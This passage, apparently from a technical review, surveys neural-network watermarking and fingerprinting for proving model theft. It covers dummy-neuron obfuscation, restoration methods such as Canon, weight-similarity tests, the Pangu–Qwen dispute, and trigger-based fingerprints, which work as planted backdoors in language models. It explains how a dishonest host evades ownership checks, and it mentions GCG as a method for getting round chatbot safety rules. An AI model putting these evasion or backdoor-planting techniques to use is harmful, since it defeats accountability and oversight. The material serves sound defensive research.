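### Attacks on the message

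A thief who knows the scheme can embed a second message with a different key to try to make the first unreadable. Nagai and colleagues tried this on three layers of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of the original 256 bits that were wrong afterwards. Random guessing would get about 50% wrong.

| Entries in w | Thief adds 256 bits | Thief adds 1,024 bits | Thief adds 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
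| 576 | 31% | 51% | 53% |
| 1,152 | 9% | 43% | 51% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% | 20% | 36% |

A mark in a larger layer is harder to erase by overwriting, because the layer has more room for both the original message and the new one. The thief doesn't know which layer holds the mark but can overwrite all of them. During overwriting in the two larger layers, the network's error stayed below 8%. But the attack requires training data, computing time and some knowledge of the scheme.

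Reordering and rescaling neurons requires none of these. The averaging protects the mark if the thief reorders the filters of the marked layer. But the weights inside each filter follow the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so if the thief reorders those neurons, the entries of w no longer line up with the columns of X. In the four-weight example, swapping the first and last weights changes the sum from 0.05 to −0.06, which flips the bit back to 0.

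Yan and colleagues extended this by adding dummy neurons, which can be inserted singly or in groups without changing any of the network's outputs. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, which makes it easy to spot, so they designed two kinds with ordinary-looking weights. The two-neuron network from the first section can illustrate both. For the input (2, 1), its hidden neurons had the values 3 and 6, and the output was 4·3 + 2·6 + 1 = 25.

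A cancelling group consists of new neurons that have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero. For example, two new neurons might both have the value 3 for this input, with outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Together they contribute 15 − 15 = 0, so the output is still 25.

A split replaces one real neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original weight. A neuron with value 6 and outgoing weight 2 can become two neurons with value 6 and outgoing weights of 5 and −3. Together they contribute 30 − 18 = 12, as before.

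The thief then rescales the new neurons and shuffles them among the old ones. Yan and colleagues work from the last layer to the first, so that splits in an earlier layer disguise the identical incoming weights in the next layer. The thief needs no data, training or knowledge of the watermark.

Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes. Five hide the message in weights, as Uchida's does. Two hide it in activations, the values that neurons take while the network runs, and two tie it to secret "passports" that the network needs to work properly. The attack defeated all nine without changing the models' performance. Most of the verification programs stopped working because a layer with extra neurons no longer fits a key with a fixed number of columns. That is a weakness of the software more than of the idea, so Yan and colleagues added a repair step that trims the layer back to its expected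 size by dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. Even with this repair, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons made the message unreadable in most cases. In one passport scheme, the hidden sentence "this is my signature" came out as gibberish after the attack added 50% more neurons.

One scheme hides a QR code, with built-in error correction, in the pattern of which weights a pruned network keeps. Yan and colleagues found that it would resist dummy neurons better than the other schemes if its software properly handled the resulting change in size.

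### Putting an altered network back in order

Removing the dummy neurons is easier than recovering the message. A defender who understands the attack can start at the first layer, merge neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other, and delete any whose combined outgoing weights are zero. When Yan and colleagues tried this, they removed every dummy neuron, but all nine messages remained unreadable because the defender did not know how the thief had rescaled the neurons. They concluded that only a defender who could compare the suspect model with the original could recover the message.

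Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had offered a way to undo reordering by giving each neuron in the marked layer an identifying code. The owner constructs 160 secret inputs, called triggers. Each neuron gives a value close to either 0 or 2.5 on each trigger, and the resulting pattern of lows and highs is its code. The codes are redundant enough that a neuron in a layer of 64 can be recognised even if about 65 of its values flip. To check a suspect model, the owner runs the triggers, reads the codes, puts the neurons back in order and then looks for the watermark.

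Reordering the neurons alone cut the success of Uchida's scheme to zero on ResNet-18, a common image network. Alignment restored it to about 95%. If the thief had also fine-tuned the model, alignment restored success to 69%, or to 90% with triggers that Li and colleagues had prepared against fine-tuned copies. If the thief had pruned the model instead, the figures were 54% and 74%. Ordinary pictures used as triggers identified only about 1% of the neurons, because neurons respond to them in such similar ways.

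De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, object that this method never puts all the neurons back and that Li and colleagues tested it only on early layers. They do without triggers and compare weights directly. For each neuron in the original model, they look for the suspect's neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity:

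cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that are proportional, such as (1, 2) and (10, 20), so rescaling does not affect the match. In the main example, the method restored the full order of the neurons even after further training equal to 2% of the original training. An approach that ranked neurons by their response to one specially learned input could no longer place 90% of them after half as much further training. The method requires the owner to provide the original model for comparison.

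Another response is to put the mark where the attacks cannot change it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* that if a filter's input is constant, certain frequency components of the filter stay exactly the same, however long training continues. For example, when a filter with three weights slides over constant input, each weight has the same effect on the output, so training changes all three by the same amount and the differences between them stay the same. If the input varies slowly, the frequency components stay nearly the same.

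One watermarking method adds a side branch to the network that smooths its input before filtering it, and uses the stable components of the branch's filters as the watermark. Reordering the filters only reorders the components, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so the owner can still check for the watermark by pairing up filters and comparing the directions of their components. On two small image networks, the detection rate stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on new data, scaling the branch's weights by 10 or 100, and shuffling its filters.

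But a thief can see the branch and overwrite its weights. Tang and colleagues therefore train the network to assign every image to a fake extra class if someone changes those weights. The protected watermark lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 92.2%. The protection is also incomplete, since attacking the branch reduced accuracy only to 72.3%, a serious loss that still leaves the model some use. Tang and colleagues did not test an attack with dummy neurons.

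In March 2026, *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* introduced Canon, a method that counters dummy neurons by restoring an obfuscated network to a compact standard form. Canon relies on the thief's need to keep the network's outputs unchanged. To do so, a group of cancelling neurons must cancel everywhere it sends values, and the copies of a split neuron must add up to the original everywhere they send theirs. Canon looks for the patterns this creates.

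Canon first runs a set of test inputs through the network and records which inputs activate each neuron. Neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs become candidates for merging. Among these, Canon keeps only groups whose values stay in a fixed proportion across inputs, and estimates that proportion. It then adds up each group's outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. In the small network above, the cancelling pair gives 5 − 5 = 0, so Canon deletes it. The split pair gives 5 − 3 = 2, so Canon merges the two neurons into one with the original outgoing weight of 2.

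Modern image networks are difficult to handle because they branch. One layer may feed several others, and some networks add the outputs of two branches or place them side by side. Canon deletes a group only if it cancels in every layer that receives it, and then rewrites those layers to match. Where two branches are added, it puts both in the same order.

The tests covered four image networks, the same nine watermarking schemes and five versions of the attack, including mixtures of all the types of dummy neuron. The attacks added 20% or 50% more neurons per step, and up to 100% in another series. In every run, the restored weights matched the clean ones and the watermark score returned to its pre-attack value. Accuracy did not change. Most restorations took well under a minute, and Canon did not change the structure of unattacked networks.

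That perfect score comes from two stages. Canon first cleans up the network, and the verifier then matches its neurons one by one with those of the original model. Without the matching, most of the watermarks remain unreadable. The table shows the share of bits that Uchida's scheme read correctly from ResNet-18 with 20% dummy neurons.

| Type of dummy neuron | After the attack | Restored by Canon alone | Restored by Canon alone, if the thief had not reordered or rescaled |
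|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 57% | 58% | 100% |
| Cancelling groups | 53% | 58% | 100% |
| Splits | 48% | 43% | 58% |

Matching neurons with the original network raised every figure to 100%. Canon removes the dummy neurons correctly, but the extractor reads by position, and the neurons' original order can't be determined from the cleaned network alone. The last column shows that the thief's reordering and rescaling cause most of the extraction errors, though merging split neurons can also change the order by itself. Of the nine schemes, only RIGA, which reads the message with a small trained network, recovered nearly all its bits without the original.

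Canon is therefore consistent with Yan and colleagues' view that a defender needs the original model, although it can undo much more complicated obfuscation than their method could. It stops at layers that mix all their inputs together, including the attention layers on which language models depend. It was tested on small images, against attacks that leave the model's outputs unchanged. Fine-tuning after the attack would disturb the exact proportions that Canon looks for.

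Checking the watermark requires the original network. But if the owner can show that every neuron in a suspect's network matches one in the original, that is already overwhelming evidence of copying, and the watermark adds little.

### Recognising a model that nobody marked

Comparing weights directly works because training starts from random weights. Two companies that train the same architecture on the same data will still end up with unrelated weights. The cosine similarity between two unrelated sets of n weights typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the similarity between a fine-tuned copy and the original stays close to 1.

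A thief can spoil this simple comparison by reordering neurons, so researchers look for quantities that reordering does not change. HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses products of weight tables. The attention layers of a language model decide which earlier words matter for the current one, and they do so by combining a "query" table W_Q with a "key" table W_K. A thief can double one and halve the other without changing the result. HuRef therefore compares the product

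M = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where X contains the model's internal vectors for a chosen set of tokens. Reordering cancels out in M just as rescaling does. HuRef computes similar products for two other pairs of tables and measures the cosine similarity between the two models' results.

According to *ImF* (2025), HuRef relies on the direction of a model's weights staying stable after initial training. Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model with a penalty that pushed its weights away from their original direction, and the model's abilities collapsed. HuRef separates a model's descendants from unrelated models by a gap in their scores. A wide gap is convincing, but it doesn't give a probability of error.

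*REEF* (2024) compares activations. Both models read the same set of texts, and for each model REEF records how similar its internal response to every text is to its response to every other text. This gives one table of similarities per model, K and L. After centring them (subtracting averages), REEF measures how well the tables agree:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

CKA stands for centred kernel alignment, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Reordering the neurons has no effect, because the similarity between the responses to two inputs is a sum over neurons, which does not depend on their order. In the two-neuron network, the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 2) give hidden values of (3, 6) and (3, 0). Multiplying these position by position and adding gives 9. With the neurons swapped, the hidden values are (6, 3) and (0, 3), and the result is still 9. CKA can also compare models of different widths.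 Rescaling all the neurons by the same factor cancels out, but rescaling each by its own factor does not.

REEF tolerated heavy further training better than HuRef. Its similarity scores stayed above 0.99 for descendants of Meta's Llama 2, including one trained on another 700 billion tokens, while HuRef's scores fell sharply for the most heavily trained ones. However, REEF uses CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues developed in 2019 to find similarities between networks trained separately from different random starts. Models that learn from similar text may organise it in similar ways, so a high score must be compared with the scores of models known to be unrelated.

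Sally Zhu and colleagues attached a probability to the answer in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They ask whether two models grew from separate random starts. If they did, the order of neurons in one has nothing to do with the order in the other, and shuffling one model's neurons should make the two neither more nor less similar. If one descends from the other, neuron 17 in the copy still resembles neuron 17 in the original, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The test makes many shuffled copies and counts how many are at least as similar as the real one:

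p = (1 + copies at least as similar) / (1 + all copies)

If none of the 999 copies is as similar, p is 0.001, so independent models would give such a result in at most one in a thousand tests, whatever data they trained on. Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair, including models with extensive further training.

A thief can defeat the test by shuffling the neurons, because then the real order is no better than a random one. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case. In many language models, two separate weight tables feed the same hidden neurons, and a thief must reorder both in the same way or the model breaks. The second test pairs up the two models' neurons using the first table, then again using the second, and checks whether the pairings agree. For unrelated models, they agree only by chance.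 This test has no exact guarantee, but in practice it worked even when Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also trace parts of models, such as the pieces of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

SeedPrints, by Yao Tong and colleagues (2025), identifies a model by traces of its random starting weights. Given random input, an untrained language model is more likely to output some tokens than others, purely because of those weights. Tong and colleagues found that traces of these biases last through training, and they use a statistical test to check whether two models share them. The method could distinguish models that differed only in their seed, the number that sets the starting weights. It works even early in training, when the weights are still changing too fast for methods like HuRef. But a shared seed is weaker evidence of copying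 than it sounds, because programmers often use the same few numbers as seeds, and two honest developers with the same software and architecture could start from identical weights.

AWM (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor to HuRef, has the clearest error rates. It finds the best pairing between two models' neurons, then compares their weight tables with a version of CKA. It classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models correctly, taking under 30 seconds per pair on one consumer graphics card. The related pairs included models changed by pruning, reinforcement learning and long further training. With only 90 unrelated pairs tested, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. This evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation, but a company accused on it alone could fairly ask for more.

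### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it presented as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips. Parts of this mixture-of-experts model exist in many versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) accused Huawei of deriving Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying an existing model's layers to create the experts and then training further.

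The paper's test is much simpler than those above. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention tables, then measures how closely the two models' values correlate across layers. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlation was 0.927. The paper also pointed to similar patterns in the two models' attention biases, which few other developers included in their models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that the model was not made by further training another company's model, and that its architecture contained important innovations. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source projects, but said that it had followed their licences and kept their copyright notices. Alibaba, whose model was allegedly used, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters could not establish who was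 behind HonestAGI.

Members of the Pangu project also criticized the method. They said they had run the same test on other models and found a correlation of 0.87 between Baichuan2-13B, from a different Chinese company, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B. If those two models are unrelated, as their developers' accounts imply, a correlation of 0.927 is much less striking than it looks.

The mathematics supports this criticism. Correlation mostly measures whether two series rise and fall together. The series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 merely because both increase. If the spread of weights tends to change similarly with depth across language models, unrelated models will score highly too. A standard deviation also reduces millions of weights to one number, discarding the neuron-by-neuron detail that makes a match hard to explain by chance. A thief could change the standard deviation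 at will by doubling a layer's query table and halving its key table.

None of this clears Huawei, because a weak test can still correctly identify a copy. Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could run a stronger test, such as pairing up the neurons of the two models and comparing them directly. If Huawei had upcycled Qwen, Pangu's attention tables would have started as copies of Qwen's, and such a test would have a good chance of detecting the copying even after much more training.

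A few days after the first accusation, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team separately alleged that colleagues had built an earlier Pangu model, with 135 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. They had allegedly added layers, widened existing ones and trained the model further. Huawei had not released that model's weights, so outsiders could not check the claim with any of these methods.

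## Ownership evidence in a model's answers

An owner who suspects that someone else's paid service is running a stolen copy of its model usually cannot compare weights, so it needs queries that a copy would answer differently from an independently trained model.

### Trigger sets for image classifiers

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) created such queries by planting a backdoor in their own networks. They chose 100 abstract images as triggers and gave each one a random label, such as "automobile", from the set the network was learning. They added two trigger images to every batch of ordinary pictures during training, so the network learned the false labels along with the true ones. To check a suspect's service, the owner submits all 100 images and counts how many of the secret labels it returns.

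Nothing in an independent classifier's training links that image to the label "automobile", so it matches the secret list only by chance. Random labels also limit the damage from a leak, because knowing ten of them doesn't help anyone guess the other ninety.

| Picture collection | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
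| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The triggers had almost no effect on accuracy. Adi and colleagues then tried to remove them, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the networks with as much data and training time as the owner had used. They adjusted either the last layer or all the layers, with and without first resetting the last layer to random values. Networks that had learned the triggers from the start of training kept roughly all of them. Those that had learned them only after normal training were more vulnerable, and the CIFAR-100 version lost many when the attacker reset the last layer and retrained all the layers.

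Moving the network to a new task did more damage to the watermark. The CIFAR-10 network still matched 72% of its triggers after retraining on STL-10, a different picture collection. An ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 matched only 24%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Because the new task used different labels, Adi and colleagues had to put the network's original last layer back to get these figures, which an owner who can only send queries cannot do.

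Each check also uses up trigger images, because the operator of the suspect service sees them and can train the network to answer them differently. The owner therefore needs spare sets. The owner must also show that it chose the labels before seeing the suspect network's answers, and Adi and colleagues use cryptographic commitments to prove this.

### Three kinds of test for language models

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines ten ways of identifying a language model by its answers. Their designers usually call these schemes fingerprints, but the ones an owner trains into a model are watermarks.

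Memorised questions and answers work much like the image triggers. In Instructional Fingerprinting (2024), the owner fine-tunes the model on requests to "decrypt" a secret string, each including the hint "THIS IS A FINGERPRINT MESSAGE". The model learns to reply "Based on my fingerprint, the decryption is", followed by a secret word. To prevent false alarms, the owner also trains it to answer other strings with "I am sorry, this is a random message".

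Anyone who reads the service's logs would notice such a request, so later schemes use questions that look more natural. Chain & Hash, by Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem, uses odd but grammatical questions and a cryptographic procedure to choose the answer word. One question is "What is the primary function of a Bougainvillea's thorny B-branch?", and the marked model's answer begins with "Every". The Perinucleus scheme (2025) uses an unlikely answer word that still makes sense. When the owner asks for the most beautiful natural phenomenon that occurs only at sunrise on one date each year, the marked model begins with "Pl" and then describes plum blossoms.

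An owner can gather ownership evidence without changing the model, by searching for a string of tokens that makes it give a chosen answer. The search starts with an arbitrary string. A program calculates which replacement tokens would make the answer more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. This method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is also used to get round chatbots' safety rules. The string depends on quirks of that model's weights, so an unrelated model should not respond to it the same way.

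ProFLingo, for example, finds a string that makes the model say the sun rises in the north. RoFL starts from random tokens, and its queries contain runs such as "otraфacticde回%ultyœuvres". It also optimises each query on a few fine-tuned versions of the model, so that the query will still work if a thief modifies the copy.

A statistical test measures the balance of words in an answer instead of checking for a particular word. It builds on the green and red tokens in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark. In 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues trained a model to prefer green tokens on one subject, such as health, and to write normally on others. The owner can ask an ordinary question, such as how to treat a sprained ankle, and count the green tokens in the answer.

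### A host that tries to fail the test

Most designers of these schemes had tested them against ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it or merging its weights with another model's. A thief who runs a service can do more, because every query and answer passes through the thief's software. Nasery and colleagues assumed a dishonest host that has all the weights and knows how the owner's scheme works, but not its secret random choices. The host has no other model of equal quality, or it would not need the stolen one. It wants the stolen model to fail the owner's test while still giving customers good answers.

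Evasion here is the share of secret queries that no longer gave the owner a match. Four benchmarks measured the loss of quality, covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and short factual questions. All losses are relative, so a model that scored 80% before a 5% loss would score 76% after it. The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 or 8 billion weights, usually carrying 16 or 128 marks.

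Nasery and colleagues named four weaknesses, and the most common was that owners look for a fixed piece of text. Suppose the marked answer to a question is "Paris", and the model's most likely first tokens are "Paris", "paris" and "The", in that order. The host can block the top two, so the answer begins with "The" and an owner who accepts only answers that start with "Paris" will reject it.

But the model may continue "The capital of France is Paris", and an owner who searches the whole answer will find the word. To prevent this, the host can also block the most likely first tokens, and words that resemble them, for the next several steps. If the secret word normally comes later in the answer, the host can privately generate several answers with different openings. A word that appears in all of them is probably the secret one, so the host makes the model less likely to produce it.

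When the host did nothing to evade Instructional Fingerprinting, an owner who searched for the secret word found it every time. The owner found it 62% of the time when the host skipped only the most likely tokens, and 12.5% of the time when the host looked ahead. The training against false alarms made this scheme easier to evade, because the second most likely first token was often "I", which led the model to answer "I am sorry, this is a random message". Changing only the first token evaded about half the checks on one Llama model and almost 70% on one Qwen model.

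Blocking likely words in every answer would annoy customers, especially those who ask short factual questions. The host can avoid much of this harm by exploiting a second weakness, overconfidence. A model gives a memorised answer with unusually high probability, so the host can limit blocking to cases where the next token's probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9. With this rule, the model answered the Bougainvillea question by saying that the thorny branches are modified branches, which is more useful than the marked answer. Some harm remains, because a model can also give an honest answer with very high probability.

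The owner cannot fix this just by training the marks in less firmly. Nasery and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which marks with lower confidence were more likely to disappear during ordinary fine-tuning. Lowering the confidence therefore hides a mark better from a host that watches probabilities, but makes it easier to lose by accident.

Optimised strings have a different weakness, which is that they look nothing like normal queries. The host can run each query through a small language model and measure how surprising it is:

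log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the small model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The result would be 3.0 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 9.2 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Nasery and colleagues compared RoFL's strings with questions people had asked a chatbot, and a small Llama model separated the two almost perfectly. The host can then refuse to answer the strange strings, which hardly affects its customers.

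The fourth weakness is that statistical marks share a pattern, which a host can detect even outside the topic chosen for the mark. Nasery and colleagues took a model that had learned to prefer green tokens on health questions and prompted it with common English words instead. About 35% of the resulting texts still showed a clear watermark. A host can compare the marked model's preferences with those of another model that uses the same tokens. Tokens that the marked model favours unusually often after a given word are probably green, and the host can make them less likely in every answer.

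### Results on ten schemes

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Evasion | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Memorised answer | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Memorised answer | 100% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Memorised answer | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | Memorised longer answer | 100% | About 5% to 10% |
| FPEdit | Memorised short phrase | 100% | About 10% |
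| MergePrint | Memorised answer to an optimised string | 100% | None |
| ProFLingo | Wrong answer after an optimised string | 100% | None |
| RoFL | Planned answer to an optimised string | 100% | None |
| EditMF | Invented fact | 94% | Very little |
| Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme | Green tokens on one subject | 65% | 8% |

Nasery and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks completely bypass all ten schemes, but their figures support this for eight at most. The detailed tests showed slightly less evasion for two of those eight, with 95% for Chain & Hash when the owner searched the whole answer and about 90% for FPEdit at the loss of quality shown. FPEdit writes its marks directly into selected weights instead of using ordinary fine-tuning. This leaves the model less overconfident, so the host has more trouble telling marked answers from unmarked ones.

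EditMF teaches the model a fact about an invented author, novel and hero, and the owner later asks who the hero is. A host that looked ahead always evaded the test when the owner asked once. When the owner asked in several wordings and needed only one correct answer, the host evaded the test about 95% of the time on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model. The 94% figure is therefore closer to the host's best case than to a typical one.

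The 65% figure for the statistical scheme also overstates the host's success. The test used 100 health questions and counted an answer as a match if an unmarked model would produce that many green tokens less than 1% of the time. After the attack, about 35 of the 100 answers still matched, while an unmarked model would be expected to produce about one match. An owner who could ask that many questions would still have strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues agree that combining queries would help the owner, but warn that the host might work out the subject of the questions and block it. The host would lose some customers if it blocked all health questions.

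The owner's other option is to match more leniently. Requiring the answer to begin with an exact phrase rarely flags a model that wasn't stolen, but it is the easiest rule to evade. Searching the whole answer is harder to evade but produces more false matches. In one test on the sunrise question, the attack changed the model's reply to "Plunge into the sea", which still counts as a match for "Pl", but so would an unrelated model's answer about planets or plants. The few Chain & Hash marks that survived the attack are doubtful evidence too, because a word like "Every" can easily appear in an unrelated model's answer.

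A distinctive answer reduces this problem. An unmarked model is very unlikely to name the hero of a novel that doesn't exist, so EditMF's owner can search the whole answer with little risk of a false match. ImF's marked answers are whole sentences, so Nasery and colleagues accepted any answer that overlapped almost entirely with the recorded one. The host could still evade every check, but the loss in model quality rose from about 5% to nearly 10%.

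A loss of 5% or even 10% matters little to a thief who paid nothing to train the model. It would matter more to one competing with the best models, where customers notice small differences. Nasery and colleagues tested chat models of modest size, but not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They recommend queries that look like normal questions, marked answers whose probabilities do not stand out, checks that do not rely on exact wording, and marks that reveal nothing about one another.

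### Multiple-choice tests and probabilistic signatures

Some schemes from 2026 follow parts of this advice. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the model must answer with A, B, C or D, so the owner doesn't have to compare wording. The method leaves the model unchanged.

For each question, the owner notes the model's normal answer and picks a different one that the model considers very unlikely. GCG then finds about 20 tokens that make the model switch to the unlikely answer. The owner keeps the question only if the switch is strong enough. If q is the probability of the target answer, the owner calculates L = log(q/(1 − q)) without the added tokens and with them, and takes

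margin = min(L with the tokens, −L without them)

For example, if the tokens raise the probability of answer C from 2% to 90%, L rises from −3.9 to 2.2 and the margin is 2.2. A bigger margin helps the switch survive changes to the model. But Wu and colleagues found that the most strongly optimised tokens also worked on unrelated models, so they stop optimising once the margin reaches a set level.

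The evaluation used 20 questions for each of four protected models and measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy or descendant of the protected model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.793 for an earlier optimised-string scheme called TRAP and 0.888 for ProFLingo. Some of the signal also passed to a student model trained on the protected model's answers.

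A high AUC means that copies usually rank above unrelated models, but an owner cannot tell from it what score should count as proof. Llama 3 8B was the hardest of the four. In its more detailed results, descendants gave the target answer to 45% of the questions on average and unrelated models to 29%, or about nine and six out of 20. In a separate test through a commercial service, the chat version of Llama 3 8B itself scored only 29%, while three unrelated models scored between 0% and 12%. A score of 29% would therefore have suggested an unrelated model in the first test but a copy in the second.

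Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew half of the secret questions and fine-tuned the model to answer them normally. With enough training, the model stopped giving the target answers to the leaked questions. It still gave the target answers to at least 70% of the other secret questions when the owner had split the added tokens into four groups across the question, and to at least 80% with eight groups.

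The splitting also makes the query look more normal to a perplexity filter. For example, a question about minerals contains short fragments after phrases such as "note this clue:". But a host that has read the paper could search for those phrases, or for multiple-choice questions with stray fragments. In the main experiments, the test became somewhat weaker when the host reworded the questions, but no host changed the answers.

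*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no secret queries. The owner sends the suspect model ordinary problems in mathematics, logic or programming. The owner then runs the suspect's answers through its own model and three unrelated public models, and records the probability each model assigns to every token. Suppose the suspect writes "therefore" where many models would write "so". If the owner's model gives that word a probability of 0.5 and the public models give it 0.1, the choice is slight evidence that the suspect came from the owner's model, and hundreds of such choices form a pattern.

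A small neural network turns this pattern into a list of numbers, z. The owner has already done the same for answers from its own model and from each public model, and has averaged them to get a reference point c for each. The score is

score = p · sim(z, c_own), where p = exp(κ sim(z, c_own)) / Σ_m exp(κ sim(z, c_m))

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum covers all four models, and κ sets how sharply the score separates them. If κ = 5 and the suspect has a similarity of 0.9 to the owner's model and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the public models, then p is 0.79 and the score is 0.71. If the similarities were 0.6 to the owner's model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 to the public models, the score would be only 0.19. The comparison with public models prevents a suspect from scoring highly just because it writes like most language models.

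With 20 queries, the AUC ranged from 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.00 for Qwen2.5 7B. The altered copies included fine-tuned, merged and quantized models, and services that gave the model extra instructions or documents. At a threshold where the method wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, it caught about 90% of the copies of three reasoning models but only 54% of the copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

Yang and colleagues did not test a malicious host that knows the method, leaving this to future work. Such a host could not pick out the owner's queries, because they look like everyone else's. To evade the test, it would have to change the model's word choices for all customers, and the results don't show how large a change it would need. A false-alarm rate of 3% is also too high for an accusation based on this test alone, and Yang and colleagues describe the result as supporting evidence, not definitive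 proof.

### Nested and code-mixed triggers

Other designers still had the model memorise answers but tried to hide the questions better. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers with two parts, a style of writing and a small cue inside it. The style might be program code and the cue a variable name such as fp_D98904. Another version uses Shakespearean English with particular word choices. The model replies "I AM A LIVE" only when both parts are present.

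Xu and colleagues taught the model this rule by training it on examples with both parts, with only the style, with only the cue, and with neither. The model learned to give the secret reply only when both parts were present. If some triggers leak, the owner can make new ones by the same rule. Every trigger produced the secret reply on three models of about 7 or 8 billion weights, and only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts did.

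| Test on a Mistral model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Code triggers | Shakespearean triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the triggers | 410 | 13 | 104 |
| Success after fine-tuning on the Dolly collection | 100% | 34% | 76% |
| Success after fine-tuning on the UltraChat collection | 100% | 98% | 89% |

The code triggers look the most natural, but further training can erase them most easily. The older scheme's conspicuous triggers survived both rounds of fine-tuning completely. Merging was a greater threat to the Shakespearean version, which still worked at least 97% of the time when the marked Mistral model made up half of the mixture. When the model's share was 30%, it worked 59% of the time with one merging method and never with another.

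Xu and colleagues also tried to expose the secret reply by starting the model off with single tokens from its vocabulary. This worked on Instructional Fingerprinting but never on the nested triggers. However, the search was general-purpose, and they did not test a host that knows the design and suppresses suspicious answers. Such a host might succeed because every trigger leads to the same reply, so seeing that reply once would let it block the reply and disable all the triggers.

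In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) write triggers that mix several languages in one sentence. They made 132 trigger-answer pairs, 11 for each of 12 languages, including Bengali, Polish and Vietnamese. They expected the marks to survive fine-tuning because most fine-tuning uses English or other widely used languages and should barely change the weights that handle these mixtures. A test on one Llama model was consistent with this. During English fine-tuning, the training signal was about 24 times weaker at the mixed-language tokens than at the tokens of plain English triggers.

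They insert each pair by editing selected weights directly. If K₀ contains the internal signals that English and Chinese text produces at a layer with weights W, they first find a change Δ for which

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

The layer therefore treats that text exactly as before. A further step concentrates the change on signals from the trigger's own language. This step can make the layer treat the other text differently, but average accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 72.3%.

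The marks worked in 93% to 99.5% of checks on four models. On the largest, with 9 billion weights, the success rate was still 88% after general fine-tuning and 95% after quantization to 4 bits. Pruning did much more damage, cutting the success rate to 68% when Cui and colleagues removed 30% of the weights and to 17% when they removed 40%. The triggers had an average perplexity of 96, close to the 89 of ordinary instructions and far below the 1,302 of garbled triggers. Language-detection software flagged about 4% of the finished queries as unusual, compared with 3% of normal ones.

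The attacker in these tests knows that the model may contain a mark but not what kind. It can alter the weights and filter strange queries, but it does not interfere with the answers. Cui and colleagues count a match only when the answer begins with the recorded text. Nasery and colleagues defeated this kind of rule by skipping the most likely first tokens. Direct editing may help by making the marked answers less conspicuous, as it did for FPEdit, but a host that knows the method could still skip the most likely first tokens without recognising any triggers.

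## What a match proves, and how false claims are made

An owner whose secret triggers work on a rival's service still has to convince a judge. The judge will want to know how often a model that wasn't stolen would also match, and whether the owner could have rigged the test.

### The odds of an innocent match

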